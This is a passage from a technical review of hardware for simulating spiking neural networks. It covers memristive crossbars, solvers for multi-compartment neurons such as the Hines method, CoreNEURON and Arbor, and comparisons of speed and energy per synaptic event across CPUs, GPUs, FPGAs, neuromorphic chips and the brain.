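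Current can also leak through devices that nobody is reading or writing. A transistor at each crossing blocks this leakage but usually makes the cell much larger than 4F². A two-terminal switch keeps the cell small, but it has to withstand the writing current and switch reliably many times.

Writing is also imprecise, because the same pulse doesn't always produce the same conductance. Syed and colleagues therefore repeated the pulses and checked the result until each cell was close enough to its target. This takes little time overall if the weights stay fixed, but a network that learns would have to do it continually or accept less accurate weights.

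### A grid that is 95% empty

A full grid for the microcircuit model would need a row and a column for each of the 77,169 neurons, giving about 6 billion crossing points. The model has 300 million synapses, so 95% of the crossing points would be empty.

This is less wasteful than it sounds, because a cell's position in the grid already gives the sender and the target, while a list of synapses has to record where each one leads. At 7 bytes per synapse, the list takes up 17 billion bits, almost three times the number of cells in the grid. Manufacturers can also make that many cells. Ielmini and Pedretti list a 32-gigabit resistive storage chip from SanDisk and Toshiba from 2013.

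But chips that compute with their cells hold far fewer. Peddie (2026) reports in *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* that TetraMem finished designing its MLX300, which can hold up to 64 million 4-bit weights, in October 2026. Five of these chips could hold the microcircuit's weights if no cell were wasted, but a full grid would take 93. In *Assessing Design Space for the Device-Circuit Codesign*, Lele, Zhang and colleagues (2025), some of them at the chipmaker TSMC, put the density advantage of such memories at only about twofold.

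The empty cells also leak. In metal-oxide devices, the high resistance is typically about 100 times the low one, so an empty crossing passes about 1% of the current of a real synapse. With 25 spikes per time step, a microcircuit neuron would receive on average 1.3 real inputs and the leakage from 24 empty crossings. The leakage would add almost a fifth to its input. Leaving the empty cells without a filament would reduce this leakage. In the devices D'Agostino, Moro and colleagues (2023) made for *DenRAM*, forming the filament lowered the resistance by a factor of about a million.

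The waste grows with the network because, if fan-out stays the same, doubling the neurons doubles the synapses but quadruples the crossing points. For the fly network that Wang and colleagues ran on Loihi 2, a full grid would have about 1,300 crossing points for every connection.

### Cells store no delays

Digital machines delay spikes with ring buffers, but a crossbar column adds up all its currents immediately. If all of a neuron's outgoing synapses have the same delay, a circuit can delay its spikes before they reach the crossbar. This would work for the fly network, where all delays are equal. In the microcircuit model, delays vary among a single neuron's synapses, so each neuron could need dozens of rows, one for each delay, and these rows would be even emptier.

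D'Agostino and colleagues instead gave each synapse its own delay circuit. An arriving spike changes the voltage on a capacitor, which then recovers through a second memristive device. When the voltage crosses a threshold, another circuit passes the spike to the device that stores the weight. In 71 test circuits, the delays ranged from 8 to 58 ms, much longer than the microcircuit's average of 1.5 ms for excitatory spikes. The range came from random differences between devices, so the team picked suitable delays from it instead of setting each one. The extra parts take up space and use energy. In a circuit simulation, the threshold circuit used two thirds of the 58.5 picojoules needed for each spike.

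### Dividing the grid into tiles

Dalgaty and colleagues propose dividing the large grid into small tiles. Each neuron tile holds the synapses between a few neighbouring neurons. The routing tiles between them are also small crossbars, but their devices act as switches. A device lets a spike through to the next tile when its resistance is low and blocks it when its resistance is high. The design then needs no cells for pairs of distant neurons that aren't connected.

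For a network of 1,024 neurons with four in each tile, this design would need almost ten times fewer devices than a single grid, but for 128 neurons it saves no devices.

The design needs more routing tiles than neuron tiles. According to *Hardware architecture and routing-aware training for optimal memory usage* (2024), the memory for routing grows in proportion to the number of tiles a spike crosses. Dalgaty and colleagues estimate that each hop takes 25 nanoseconds and 1.6 picojoules, four times the energy of delivering a spike within a tile. These energy figures assume 10-nanosecond pulses, but in their simulations, reliable operation required pulses of about 100 nanoseconds, so the real energy could be up to ten times higher. *Scaling Limits of Memristor-Based Routers for Asynchronous Neuromorphic Systems* (2023) explains that leakage adds up in the routing tiles too, which limits their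 size.

Tiling works best when most spikes travel a short distance. In the simulated AI tasks of Dalgaty and colleagues, 95% of spikes stayed within their tile because the training discouraged long connections. A brain modeller, however, has to accept the wiring as it is. The microcircuit model suits tiling particularly badly because its connections within and between populations are random, so no arrangement of tiles would keep most spikes local.

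Larger models would benefit more from being split across separate grids. About half of a cortical neuron's synapses come from its own patch, so each patch could have its own set of grids, with routers connecting the patches. The waste would then no longer grow with the square of the network's size, but the grids within each patch would still be about 95% empty. So far, Dalgaty and colleagues have built only test circuits with four or eight devices per tile.

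### A hippocampal network with 179 neurons

In *Scaled Hippocampus-inspired Neural Networks on Neuromorphic Memristive Hardware*, Kilgore, Kopsick and colleagues (2026) ran a scaled-down model of CA3, a region of the hippocampus involved in memory, on memristive devices. The full model has 89,226 neurons and 250 million synapses, but their chip has only 20,000 devices, in grids of 25 × 25. They therefore reduced the model to 179 neurons and 17,996 synapses, and used an automated search to find connection probabilities and background currents that kept it active and rhythmic.

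Shrinking the network also made it much denser, with 56% of all possible connections present instead of about 3%. The experiment therefore doesn't test how well crossbars handle the sparse wiring of a real brain.

Even at this density, a full grid would have needed 32,041 crossing points, more than the chip has, so Kilgore and colleagues packed the connections into strips. For excitatory connections, their program repeatedly picked 12 senders and one receiver at random and gave them a strip of 12 devices. When it could find no more free combinations, it switched to strips of five. The network took up 18,316 devices, so almost none were wasted, but reading it took longer. An excitatory neuron connects to about 86 others of its type, each in a different strip, so one spike requires about 86 reads instead of the one a full grid would need. Blocks with several receivers would have needed fewer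 reads, but they made the network lose its rhythm.

A processor on an FPGA board calculated the neurons digitally, with converters between it and the grids of memristive devices. All the devices had the same target conductance, so they recorded which neurons were connected but not individual weights. Many devices were stuck, typically at a very high conductance, and the software measured their currents in advance and subtracted them.

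The network stayed active and rhythmic throughout a trial lasting three seconds of model time. It scored better with the real devices than with simulated, noise-free ones. Kilgore and colleagues think the noise made up for the regularity the strips introduced, though three seconds of activity is little evidence for this.

The trial took ten days, about 290,000 times longer than real time, largely because the system waited 100 ms between reads and used only one grid at a time. Better software could make it faster, but size is a harder limit than speed. The fly network on 12 Loihi 2 chips has more than 800 times as many connections as the network in the trial, and the microcircuit model has almost 17,000 times as many synapses.

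## Simulating neurons with dendrites and ion channels

The networks described so far consist of point neurons. Real neurons receive most of their input on branching dendrites, where ion channels can strengthen or weaken a signal on its way to the cell body. Multi-compartment models represent this by dividing each neuron into coupled pieces, which adds much calculation but no extra spikes.

### The equation for coupled compartments

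Each compartment is a small leaky circuit like a point neuron, with a resistor connecting it to each neighbour. Wybo, Ewert and colleagues (2026), in *A NEST-based framework unlocks massively parallel simulation of networks of multi-compartment neurons*, give an equation of this form for compartment i:

c_i dV_i/dt = Σ_j g_ij (V_j − V_i) + g_L (E_L − V_i) + I_channels + I_synapses

Here c_i is the capacitance, g_ij is the conductance between compartments i and j, and g_L and E_L are the conductance and resting voltage of the leak. The first term is the current flowing in from neighbouring compartments.

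Ion channels are pores that open and close with the voltage. Most models describe them with gates. A gate has a value y between 0 (closed) and 1 (open), which moves towards a target y_∞ with a time constant τ_y. Over one time step,

y(t + Δt) = y_∞ + (y(t) − y_∞) · e^(−Δt/τ_y).

For example, a gate at 0.2 with a target of 0.8 and a time constant of ten steps moves to 0.257 in one step. A simulator of integrate-and-fire neurons calculates its exponential once, before the run. For ion channels, the gate's target y_∞ and time constant τ_y both depend on the voltage, so the simulator has to calculate a new exponential for every gate in every compartment at every step.

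### Solving for the voltages with the Hines method

The voltages are harder to update because each depends on its neighbours. The simplest approach uses the neighbours' voltages from the previous step, but this fails when the coupling is strong. Suppose two compartments are at 10 and 0 mV, and the conductance between them is twice c/Δt. The first falls by 20 mV and the second rises by 20 mV, which leaves them at −10 and 20 mV. The gap triples, and it keeps growing with every step.

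Simulators avoid this with the implicit Euler method, which uses the neighbours' new voltages even though they are still unknown. This gives one linear equation per compartment, and the simulator must solve the equations together. For n compartments, ordinary elimination takes on the order of n³ operations. Michael Hines published a method in 1984 that takes only about n, because dendrites form a tree. Every compartment except the cell body has one parent, the neighbour closer to the cell body. The method works from the tips of the tree to the cell body and then back out.

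Take a cell body S with two dendrites, A and B. To keep the numbers simple, let c/Δt and both coupling conductances equal 1, and leave out the leak and the channels. All three compartments start at rest. A synapse on A then delivers enough charge to raise A by 12 mV if it were isolated. With voltages measured from rest, the equations are

2A − S = 12
2B − S = 0
3S − A − B = 0.

1. Starting at the tips, the first two equations give A = 6 + S/2 and B = S/2.
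2. Substituting both into the third gives 2S = 6, so S = 3 mV.
3. Going back out, A = 7.5 mV and B = 1.5 mV.

The three voltages add up to 12 mV, so the charge has spread through the cell without any being lost. For a larger tree, let d_i be the number that multiplies V_i in its own equation and b_i the number on the right-hand side. Moving inwards, the program folds each compartment i into its parent p:

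d_p ← d_p − g²/d_i and b_p ← b_p + g b_i/d_i,

where g is the conductance between them. Moving outwards, it calculates V_i = (b_i + g V_p)/d_i. As *Efficient Tree Solver for Hines Matrices on the GPU* (2018) explains, the program only has to keep track of each compartment's parent. A and B can be processed at the same time, but S has to wait for both, and this dependency makes the method awkward to run on thousands of GPU threads.

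### What a detailed neuron costs

The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on its number of equations and the time step. *CoreNEURON* (Kumbhar, Hines and colleagues, 2019) describes a cortex model from the Swiss Blue Brain Project with about 450 compartments and 4,000 synapses per neuron. The average neuron needs about 20,000 equations, including those for its synapses, and the simulator solves them at each 0.025 ms time step.

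The table compares this neuron with a point neuron and a simpler detailed neuron, which has 300 compartments, each with a voltage and the three gates of the classic sodium and potassium channels. All three neurons receive as many synaptic events as an average neuron in the microcircuit model.

| Per neuron | Point neuron | 300 compartments | Blue Brain neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 2 | 1,200 | 20,000 |
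| Steps per second of model time | 10,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Equation updates per second | 20,000 | 48 million | 800 million |
| Synaptic events per second | 12,400 | 12,400 | 12,400 |
| Updates per event | 1.6 | 3,900 | 65,000 |

By this count, simulating a detailed neuron takes between 2,400 and 40,000 times as much computation as simulating a point neuron, and delivering spikes becomes a minor part of the total.

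Whether arithmetic limits a simulation's speed depends on where the data are stored. A single neuron's data fit in a processor's cache. When Wybo and colleagues profiled a single neuron, the Hines method took at most 17% of the time, and most of the rest was spent computing exponentials for the ion channels. Kumbhar and colleagues report that the channel and synapse calculations in large networks are limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which data arrive from memory. *Telling neuronal apples from oranges* (2019) found that bandwidth limits depend less on the neuron's shape than on the type of synapse, in particular on whether the synaptic current depends on the local voltage.

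Adding dendrites and ion channels shifts the work towards arithmetic, but the simulation still depends on memory. The larger change is in how the program accesses memory. It can store the ion-channel gate values of all compartments side by side and read them in order, which CPUs and GPUs do well, whereas spike delivery jumps between random addresses.

### CoreNEURON and Arbor

NEURON is the most widely used simulator for detailed neurons. It stores all the properties of one channel together, then those of the next, so reading one property from every channel means skipping through memory. CoreNEURON, a faster engine for the same models, stores each property in its own contiguous array. Kumbhar and colleagues found that CoreNEURON ran 2 to 7 times faster than NEURON and used 4 to 7 times less memory.

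On a GPU, CoreNEURON can assign one thread to each neuron. Neighbouring threads work on the same compartment number in different neurons, and the program stores those compartments next to one another in memory. This works well if the neurons have the same shape. If they branch differently, their parent compartments are scattered in memory, and the simulation can take up to twice as long. A second layout, which groups compartments by their distance from the cell body, removes part of this slowdown.

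*Arbor* (Abi Akar, Küsters and colleagues, 2019) is a simulator written from scratch that also uses one GPU thread per neuron. On the same CPUs, it ran more than 20 times faster than NEURON for networks of more than 256 neurons, mainly because it used memory and cache better. With 16,384 unconnected or barely connected neurons on one node (one computer of a cluster), the GPU version was only slightly faster than the CPU version, at 72 seconds against 79, but the GPU node used 28% less energy. With only 32 neurons, the GPU version was six times slower than the CPU version because most of its threads were idle.

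Spreading a network over more nodes has the same effect, since each GPU then holds fewer neurons. In a densely connected network of 16,384 neurons, a single CPU node and a single GPU node were about equally fast, but 64 CPU nodes were twice as fast as 64 GPU nodes. Larger networks avoid the problem. *Plastic Arbor* (2024) reports that a network of a million complex neurons kept well over 80% efficiency when the number of nodes grew eightfold.

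### DeepDendrite and Jaxley

DeepDendrite uses several GPU threads for each neuron. *A GPU-based computational framework that bridges neuron simulation and artificial intelligence* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) treats the Hines method as a scheduling problem. A compartment is ready once all its children are finished, and at each step the program picks the deepest ready compartments, up to one per thread. In a tree of 15 compartments, four threads reduced the inward pass from 14 steps to 5. In realistic neurons, 16 threads reduced the number of steps to 7 to 10% of the original. More threads would hardly help, because the longest branch still has to be processed in order.

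This made the solve about 15 times faster than CoreNEURON's on a GPU, and a complete simulation 8 times faster. The second figure seems to conflict with the 17% that Wybo and colleagues measured, since eliminating 17% of the work would speed up a program by only 1.2 times. But that was on a CPU. A GPU can update all the channels at once, which leaves the solve as the bottleneck. If the eightfold gain came from the solve alone, the solve must have taken at least seven eighths of CoreNEURON's time. (Zhang and colleagues also report gains of 60 to 1,500 times over NEURON, but NEURON was using a single CPU thread.)

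Jaxley, by Deistler, Kadhim and colleagues (2025), is built on JAX, a machine learning library, and is designed mainly to fit a model's parameters. Few of these parameters can be measured directly, so for many studies fast fitting matters more than the speed of a single run. Like the software that trains AI networks, Jaxley can calculate how a small change in each parameter would alter the result. This calculation took 144 seconds on one A100 GPU for a network of 2,000 detailed neurons with 3.2 million adjustable parameters. Testing the parameters one at a time would have taken more than two years.

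The next table gives speeds relative to the brain. The networks differ, so it doesn't rank the programs.

| Software | Network | Machine | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbor | 16,384 neurons, about 130 compartments and 10,000 synapses each | 1 CPU node | 1,700 |
| Arbor | same | 1 GPU node | 1,750 |
| Arbor | same | 64 CPU nodes | 30 |
| Arbor | same | 64 GPU nodes | 61 |
| Jaxley | 2,000 neurons, 1 million synapses in total | 1 A100 GPU | 105 |

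### A mouse cortex on Fugaku

In November 2025, Kuriyama, Akira and colleagues presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex with 9 million multi-compartment neurons and 26 billion synapses. They ran it on 145,728 nodes of Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that has CPUs but no GPUs. According to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), the model covers 86 connected brain regions and uses the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections.

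Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who co-led the project, told GeekWire that each neuron has hundreds of compartments and that simulating one second took no more than 32 seconds. Arbor reached about the same speed on 64 CPU nodes, but the project's network had 550 times as many neurons. Arkhipov added that even much smaller simulations with this level of detail often run thousands of times slower than real time.

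The speed came from using a very large number of processors. Each node held about 62 neurons, or 1.3 per core, so adding more cores would bring little further speed unless the program split single neurons across them, as DeepDendrite does across GPU threads.

The neurons are also simpler than the Blue Brain ones. Neulite's *Publication*, a page by the simulation software's developers, says the run used the "perisomatic" model. According to Neulite's *Specifications and Limitations*, this model takes the shape of the dendrites from real neurons but places the main ion channels around the cell body and replaces the axon with a simplified one. Fewer channels mean fewer exponentials to compute, so the run is a poor guide to how fast neurons with active channels throughout their dendrites can be simulated.

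The run showed that a supercomputer can handle a model of this size and detail, but it gives much less evidence that the model behaves like a cortex. The university's announcement doesn't mention any comparison of the simulated activity with recordings from mice, and the Allen Institute says the simulated cortex is in a resting state. The model has no plasticity, no neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust the activity of whole regions) and no detailed sensory input. Arkhipov cautioned that building such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate."

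Arkhipov also expects a macaque brain with 6 billion neurons to fit on Fugaku. At the same speed per neuron, one second of its activity would take almost six hours to simulate. Simulations at the scale of the human brain, such as the 100-trillion-synapse run in *CerebroSim* (2026), use point neurons.

### Dendrites on dedicated hardware

The main published results for SpiNNaker, Loihi 2 and the FPGA clusters all come from simulations of point neurons, so their performance on detailed neurons has to be estimated.

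SpiNNaker can run any neuron model that fits in a core's memory, but its cores are slow. Rhodes and colleagues needed 67 microseconds to update 64 point neurons, or about 1 microsecond each. The 300-compartment neuron has 600 times as many equations, so a core simulating one such neuron would run about 25 times slower than real time, and computing the exponentials would slow it further. SpiNNaker2 should do better because each core has a circuit for exponentials.

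An FPGA can be configured with a circuit designed for the compartment equation. The speed of the INC-3000 hardly depends on the neuron model, but only because its FPGAs spend most of each step waiting for one another. With hundreds of compartments per neuron, the updates would take most of the time. Each neuron circuit in neuroAIx handles 255 neurons and starts on a new one every 5.3 nanoseconds. If it could start on a new compartment that often, neurons with 300 compartments each would take about 400 microseconds per step, which is 16 times slower than real time with steps of 0.025 ms. The inward and outward passes of the Hines method would roughly double this. A circuit with ion channels would also take up more of the chip, so fewer would fit.

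On Loihi 2, a single neuron program could simulate a few compartments. For larger dendritic trees, each compartment could be a separate neuron that sends its voltage to its neighbours as the value of a spike. The voltages would arrive one time step late, which makes the simulation unstable when the coupling is strong, so the time steps would have to be very short.

On BrainScaleS-2, users model a neuron with dendrites by linking neuron circuits through adjustable resistances. Current flows between the circuits as it does between the compartments of a dendrite, so the system needs no solver. All the circuits run at once, so a neuron with ten compartments runs as fast as a neuron with one, at 1,000 times real time.

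### Which hardware benefits from more detail

Detailed neurons need more arithmetic and proportionally less communication than simple ones, which seems to favour GPUs and other processors with many arithmetic units. But analog circuits take no longer to run a complex neuron than a simple one, so they should be the better choice as neurons become more detailed.

The evidence for GPUs is good but incomplete. DeepDendrite shows that a GPU can process branching neurons efficiently. Wybo and colleagues put the advantage of GPUs over CPUs at 1.5 to 3 times for point neurons and expect it to grow with the number of compartments, but they did not test this prediction. Arbor's results show that the advantage disappears when each GPU has too few neurons, and the largest detailed simulation described here ran on CPUs.

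Analog circuits have an advantage in time, but simulating many detailed neurons with them would take a very large number of chips. A BrainScaleS-2 chip has 512 neuron circuits, so a 300-compartment neuron would take up more than half of it. Simulating the mouse cortex this way would take over 5 million chips. The circuits also provide a fixed set of currents, so adding a new type of ion channel could mean designing a new chip, whereas CoreNEURON or Jaxley users only have to write a new equation.

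Analog hardware looks better for neurons with a few compartments. Each BrainScaleS-2 circuit has 256 synapses. The average neuron in the mouse cortex model has about 2,900, so it would need 12 circuits even as a point neuron. Those same 12 circuits could simulate up to 12 compartments if the synapses were spread evenly among them.

The choice thus depends on how much detail a study needs. Wybo and colleagues built a small network of two-compartment neurons that learned to link a context signal to a group of neurons after a single 25 ms stimulus, while the same network with point neurons failed. Other studies need far more detail. Zhang and colleagues modelled a human neuron with each of its 25,000 dendritic spines, the tiny protrusions that receive most excitatory input, and found that it leaked more current and responded less linearly than the usual approximation predicts. With two compartments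 per spine, that one neuron would fill about 100 BrainScaleS-2 chips. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a single A100 GPU could run networks of up to 10,000 detailed neurons.

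## Comparing speed and energy across machines and with the brain

CPUs, GPUs, FPGAs, SpiNNaker and IPUs have all run the full microcircuit model, but networks of detailed neurons have no common benchmark. The table gives the main results from 2018 to October 2026. Most of the figures come from the review by Senk and colleagues, which also describes how each group measured power. Energy is in nanojoules (nJ) per synaptic event.

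| Year | Machine | Process node (nm) | Real-time factor | Energy per event (nJ) | What the power figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | NEST, 3 computers | 22 | 4.58 | 5,800 | computers, plus an estimate for the network switch |
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 130 | 20 | 5,900 | wall power: boards, switch, power supplies and fans |
| 2018 | GeNN, V100 GPU | 12 | 1.84 | 470 | workstation, estimated from one with a different GPU |
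| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 130 | 1.00 | 600 | wall power, as in 2018 |
| 2021 | NeuronGPU, RTX 2080 Ti | 12 | 1.06 | 250 | workstation at the wall |
| 2021 | GeNN, Titan RTX | 12 | 0.70 | not reported | |
| 2022 | NEST, 1 computer | 7 | 0.67 | 330 | computer |
| 2022 | NEST, 2 computers | 7 | 0.53 | 480 | computers |
| 2022 | INC-3000, 305 FPGAs | 28 | 0.25 | 284 or 783 | later measurement, or worst case from data sheets |
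| 2023 | NEST GPU, RTX 4090 | 5 | 0.39 | 104 | workstation |
| 2023 | GeNN, RTX 4090 | 5 | 0.27 | 74 | workstation |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs | 28 | 0.05 | 48 | FPGA boards, including external memory |
| 2024 | Single FPGA | 10 | 0.79 | 21 or 9 | board, or FPGA alone |
| 2024 | BrainScaleS-1 (reduced network) | 180 | 0.0001 | under 12 | whole system, assumed to draw 2,000 watts |
| 2026 | 4 IPUs | 7 | 0.044 | 13 | chips only |

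BrainScaleS-1 shouldn't be ranked with the others, because its network had a tenth as many neurons and less than 1% as many synapses as theirs.

### Why faster machines also use less energy

Senk and colleagues find that simulation time and energy per event fell together, each by about two orders of magnitude. This is mostly because energy is power multiplied by running time, and the machines differ much less in power than in speed. For the full-size runs up to 2023, power calculated from the table varied about fivefold, from about 230 to 1,200 watts, while real-time factors varied 400-fold. The neuroAIx boards drew 929 watts, compared with about 260 for the RTX 4090 workstation running GeNN, but they used less energy because they finished more than five times sooner.

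The rule fails when the extra speed comes from extra hardware. In 2018, NEST ran almost twice as fast on 12 computers as on three, but its energy per event rose from 5,800 to 9,900 nJ. A slower machine can also use less energy if it draws much less power. The single FPGA was almost three times slower than GeNN on the RTX 4090 but used less energy per event, because its board drew only 45 watts.

### How speed depends on the process node

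Senk and colleagues find that the real-time factor of CPUs and GPUs falls roughly with the square of the process node, so a chip with features half as wide runs the model about four times faster. They attribute this to the number of transistors. Halving a transistor's width and length lets four times as many fit on a chip of the same size. If the chip's power stays the same and the software can use all the extra transistors, the chip does four times as much work in the same time.

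The assumption about power is known as Dennard scaling, and Senk and colleagues acknowledge that it has become less and less accurate for digital chips below 65 nm, which include all the CPUs and GPUs in the table. The fit is also loose, with real-time factors from 0.70 to 1.84 among the three GPUs made at 12 nm. Newer GeNN software alone made the V100 almost three times faster, so the trend reflects improvements in both chips and software.

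A quadratic curve through the CPU and GPU results is roughly q = 0.009 n², where q is the real-time factor and n is the process node in nanometres. The next table applies this curve to the other machines. SpiNNaker and the FPGA clusters do far better than it predicts.

| Machine | Chips | Real-time factor predicted from node | Measured | Faster than predicted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker, 2018 | 217 | 152 | 20 | 8 times |
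| SpiNNaker, 2019 | 404 | 152 | 1.00 | 150 times |
| INC-3000 | 305 | 7.1 | 0.25 | 28 times |
| neuroAIx | 35 | 7.1 | 0.05 | 140 times |
| Single FPGA | 1 | 0.9 | 0.79 | 1.1 times |
| IPUs | 4 | 0.44 | 0.044 | 10 times |

The process node describes a single chip, so it does not account for the part of this advantage that comes from using more chips. The single FPGA has a newer node than either cluster, yet it is hardly faster than a CPU or GPU of its generation would be. The clusters differ from the other machines in getting many chips to work together on one small network. CPUs do this poorly, as the 12-computer run showed, and Senk and colleagues say that researchers have hardly explored it for GPUs.

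### Would dedicated chips on a modern node reach 100 times real time?

Senk and colleagues extrapolate the square law from the best SpiNNaker and FPGA results. The FPGA system, neuroAIx, has a real-time factor of 0.05 at 28 nm, so it would reach 0.01, or 100 times real time, at about 12.5 nm (28/√5). SpiNNaker has a factor of 1 at 130 nm and would reach 0.01 at 13 nm. They conclude that dedicated hardware on a modern node could plausibly run at 100 times real time, while CPUs and GPUs would struggle to reach even ten times without major progress in algorithms.

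This is an extrapolation by people who built the systems they compare. They include the leaders of SpiNNaker, neuroAIx and BrainScaleS, as well as the developers of NEST and GeNN, so the review isn't biased towards one technology. The more serious problem is that smaller transistors speed up the work inside a chip, but these machines spend much of their time sending messages between chips.

To run at 100 times real time, a machine must finish each 0.1 ms step in one microsecond. In neuroAIx, a message between two boards takes 0.8 microseconds, and every step needs two such exchanges in a row. *neuroAIx-Framework* reports that the 35 boards reached only 34 times real time even with a network of 77 neurons, which required almost no computation. Faster arithmetic alone could not have raised that speed. Heittmann and colleagues found the same limitation in the INC-3000, and neuroAIx ran faster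 than that machine mainly because it had better links, not smaller transistors.

Newer FPGAs could also reduce the communication delay. *neuroAIx-Framework* mentions some with links up to eight times faster, which would remove most of the delay if it shrank by the same factor. But a single neuroAIx board, which exchanges no messages with other boards, still needs 0.8 microseconds per step for the same 77 neurons. Reaching 100 times real time with the full model would therefore require both faster circuits and faster links. Senk and colleagues also call a suitable communication architecture critical.

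The IPU result came out after the review and is the closest thing to a test of the extrapolation. At 7 nm, the line through neuroAIx gives a real-time factor of 0.003, or 320 times real time, while the IPUs reached 22.7 times. This doesn't refute the extrapolation, because IPUs are AI chips rather than dedicated simulation chips. It does show that a modern node with all synapses in on-chip memory isn't enough to reach the predicted speed, because the IPUs also had to synchronise after every step and became slower when Schöfmann and colleagues doubled their number.

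The IPUs also weaken the prediction for mass-produced hardware, because these commercial chips ran at well over ten times real time with a new algorithm. This result suggests that the layout of memory and communication matters more than whether a chip was designed for spiking networks. SpiNNaker2, at 22 nm, would be a more direct test. If it fell on the line through SpiNNaker, it would run the model 35 times faster than real time, but nobody has published such a run.

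### How accounting changes the rankings

Researchers have measured power at the chip, at the board and at the wall socket, and the choice of where to measure can change the result by a factor of two or more. On the single FPGA, the chip drew 16.3 watts and the whole board drew 44.9 watts. For NeuronGPU on the RTX 2080 Ti, an estimate based on the GPU alone gave 180 nJ per event, and a later measurement of the whole workstation gave 250 nJ.

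The INC-3000's energy ranking changed when its consumption was measured rather than estimated. The neuroAIx group first used the manufacturer's data sheets to estimate a worst case of 783 nJ per event, more than SpiNNaker or NEST on a single computer. For the 2025 review, Senk and colleagues measured the original configuration during a 15-minute run and got 284 nJ, less than either. The speed was the same in both cases. Schmidt and colleagues used the higher figure in 2024 when they compared BrainScaleS-1 with other machines.

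Energy figures also depend on whether idle hardware is counted. Rhodes and colleagues needed only 6.6 of the 12 SpiNNaker boards in their DC run. If the machine could switch off the unused boards, its energy per event would fall from 600 to roughly 400 nJ, which is between the figures for NEST on one computer and on two.

For the most efficient machines, the choice of which parts to count changes the energy figure by as much as the machines differ from each other. The figure for the IPUs covers only the chips, while the figure for neuroAIx covers the board. The two would be equal if the host computer and other parts of the IPU system drew another 750 watts. This seems unlikely for one host computer, so the IPUs probably use less energy per event than neuroAIx even when their power is measured at the wall.

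The comparison between the IPUs and the single FPGA is less certain. Lindqvist and Podobas report 9 nJ per event for the FPGA without its board, which would make it the most efficient of all. But they also say it drew 16.3 watts for 8.13 seconds, or 133 joules, to simulate ten seconds of activity. Dividing that by the usual 9.6 billion events gives 14 nJ, slightly more than the IPUs. The same calculation for the whole board gives 38 nJ instead of the reported 21 nJ. The reason for the discrepancy is unclear. Both readings are upper limits because they are based on the highest power multiplied by the running time, so the FPGA and the IPUs are best treated as equal at the chip level.

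A machine's energy advantage also depends on which system it is compared with. *neuroAIx-Framework* reports that its machine used ten times less energy per event than the state of the art. This holds against NEST on two computers, which used 480 nJ per event. The advantage falls to about 1.5 times against GeNN on the RTX 4090, which was measured later and used 74 nJ with the more demanding Poisson drive.

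### The brain's energy per synaptic event

A rough estimate for the brain needs only three numbers. A human brain draws about 20 watts, has about 100 trillion synapses and fires about one spike per neuron per second on average. Each synapse then handles about one event per second, so

20 W / (10¹⁴ synapses × 1 event per second) = 2 × 10⁻¹³ J,

or 0.2 picojoules. This is about 65,000 times less than the 13 nJ of the IPUs.

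Van Albada and colleagues derive a range of 19 to 760 femtojoules, or 0.019 to 0.76 picojoules, for the cortex alone. They start from the finding that mammalian brains use about 0.3 watts per billion neurons, roughly half of it in the cortex. In humans, about a fifth of the neurons are in the cortex, so 0.15 watts supply 200 million cortical neurons. With 10,000 synapses each and four spikes per second,

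0.15 W / (2 × 10⁸ × 10⁴ × 4 per second) = 19 femtojoules.

The upper end of the range assumes an average firing rate of 0.1 spikes per second instead of four. Recordings from inside cells suggest the lower rate. Electrodes placed outside cells tend to miss neurons that rarely fire, so their recordings may overstate the average. Both calculations use the same measured power for the cortex, so fewer spikes mean more energy per event. Uncertainty about the firing rate accounts for the whole 40-fold range.

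The IPUs therefore use between 17,000 and 690,000 times as much energy per event as the cortex. Senk and colleagues write that machines using 10 to 12 nJ per event are five to six orders of magnitude above the brain, which fits the lower estimate of the brain's energy use. With the upper estimate, the gap is only slightly more than four orders of magnitude.

Firing rate affects machines in the same way, because most of them draw nearly constant power. BrainScaleS-1's figure is low partly because its reduced network has a high firing rate.

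### What the brain's figure includes

The brain's figure comes from its total energy use, so it is closer to a wall-socket measurement than to a chip reading. It includes the energy for spikes, synapses and keeping the cells alive when they are silent. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* cites evidence that signalling at synapses uses the largest share. Most of this energy is used to pump ions back across the receiving neuron's membrane after they have flowed through its open channels. *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks* notes that estimates for the mammalian cortex usually show synaptic transmission using more energy than spikes. The figure leaves out the heart and lungs that supply the brain, just as the machine figures leave out room cooling.

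The brain also uses this energy for learning and for dendrites with ion channels, both of which the benchmark omits. A machine that simulated these features would use more energy per event, so the comparison favors the machines. However, the IPUs simulate their network 22.7 times faster than the brain runs, and they can run a different network after a few minutes of preparation.

### Where silicon spends its energy

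Very little of the energy goes into arithmetic. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate of 20 femtojoules for adding two 32-bit numbers. A synaptic event needs one such addition, so the arithmetic takes about as much energy as the lowest estimate for a whole synaptic event in the brain. Fetching the two numbers from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, about 64,000 times as much as adding them. Lindqvist and Podobas also cite a finding that executing an instruction can take up to 1,000 times more energy than the calculation itself.

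Memory access doesn't explain the whole gap, though. *neuroAIx-Framework* counts 8 bytes for each synapse read from external memory, which is the same size as the 1.3 nJ fetch. That fetch accounts for less than 3% of the machine's 48 nJ per event. Most of the rest goes to keeping the boards on, since an idle board draws almost as much power as one running the simulation. SpiNNaker had the same problem in 2018, when its network switch, cooling and power supply used half of the total.

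The IPUs have no external memory to read during a simulation, but their cores also spend much of their time on things other than delivering synaptic events. At 1.85 gigahertz, a core goes through about 8,100 clock cycles in each 4.4-microsecond step and delivers an average of 16 synaptic events, which is about 500 cycles per event. It uses some of those cycles to update neurons and add up the ring buffers, and many others to exchange spikes or wait for the busiest core.

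The brain has no common clock that makes every neuron wait for the slowest, and each synapse stores its strength where it is used, so the strength doesn't have to be fetched. Like these machines, the brain uses a lot of resources to send signals over a distance. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* points to the large volume of white matter, the tissue that carries long-range connections, as a sign of this.

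## Scaling up to whole mammalian brains

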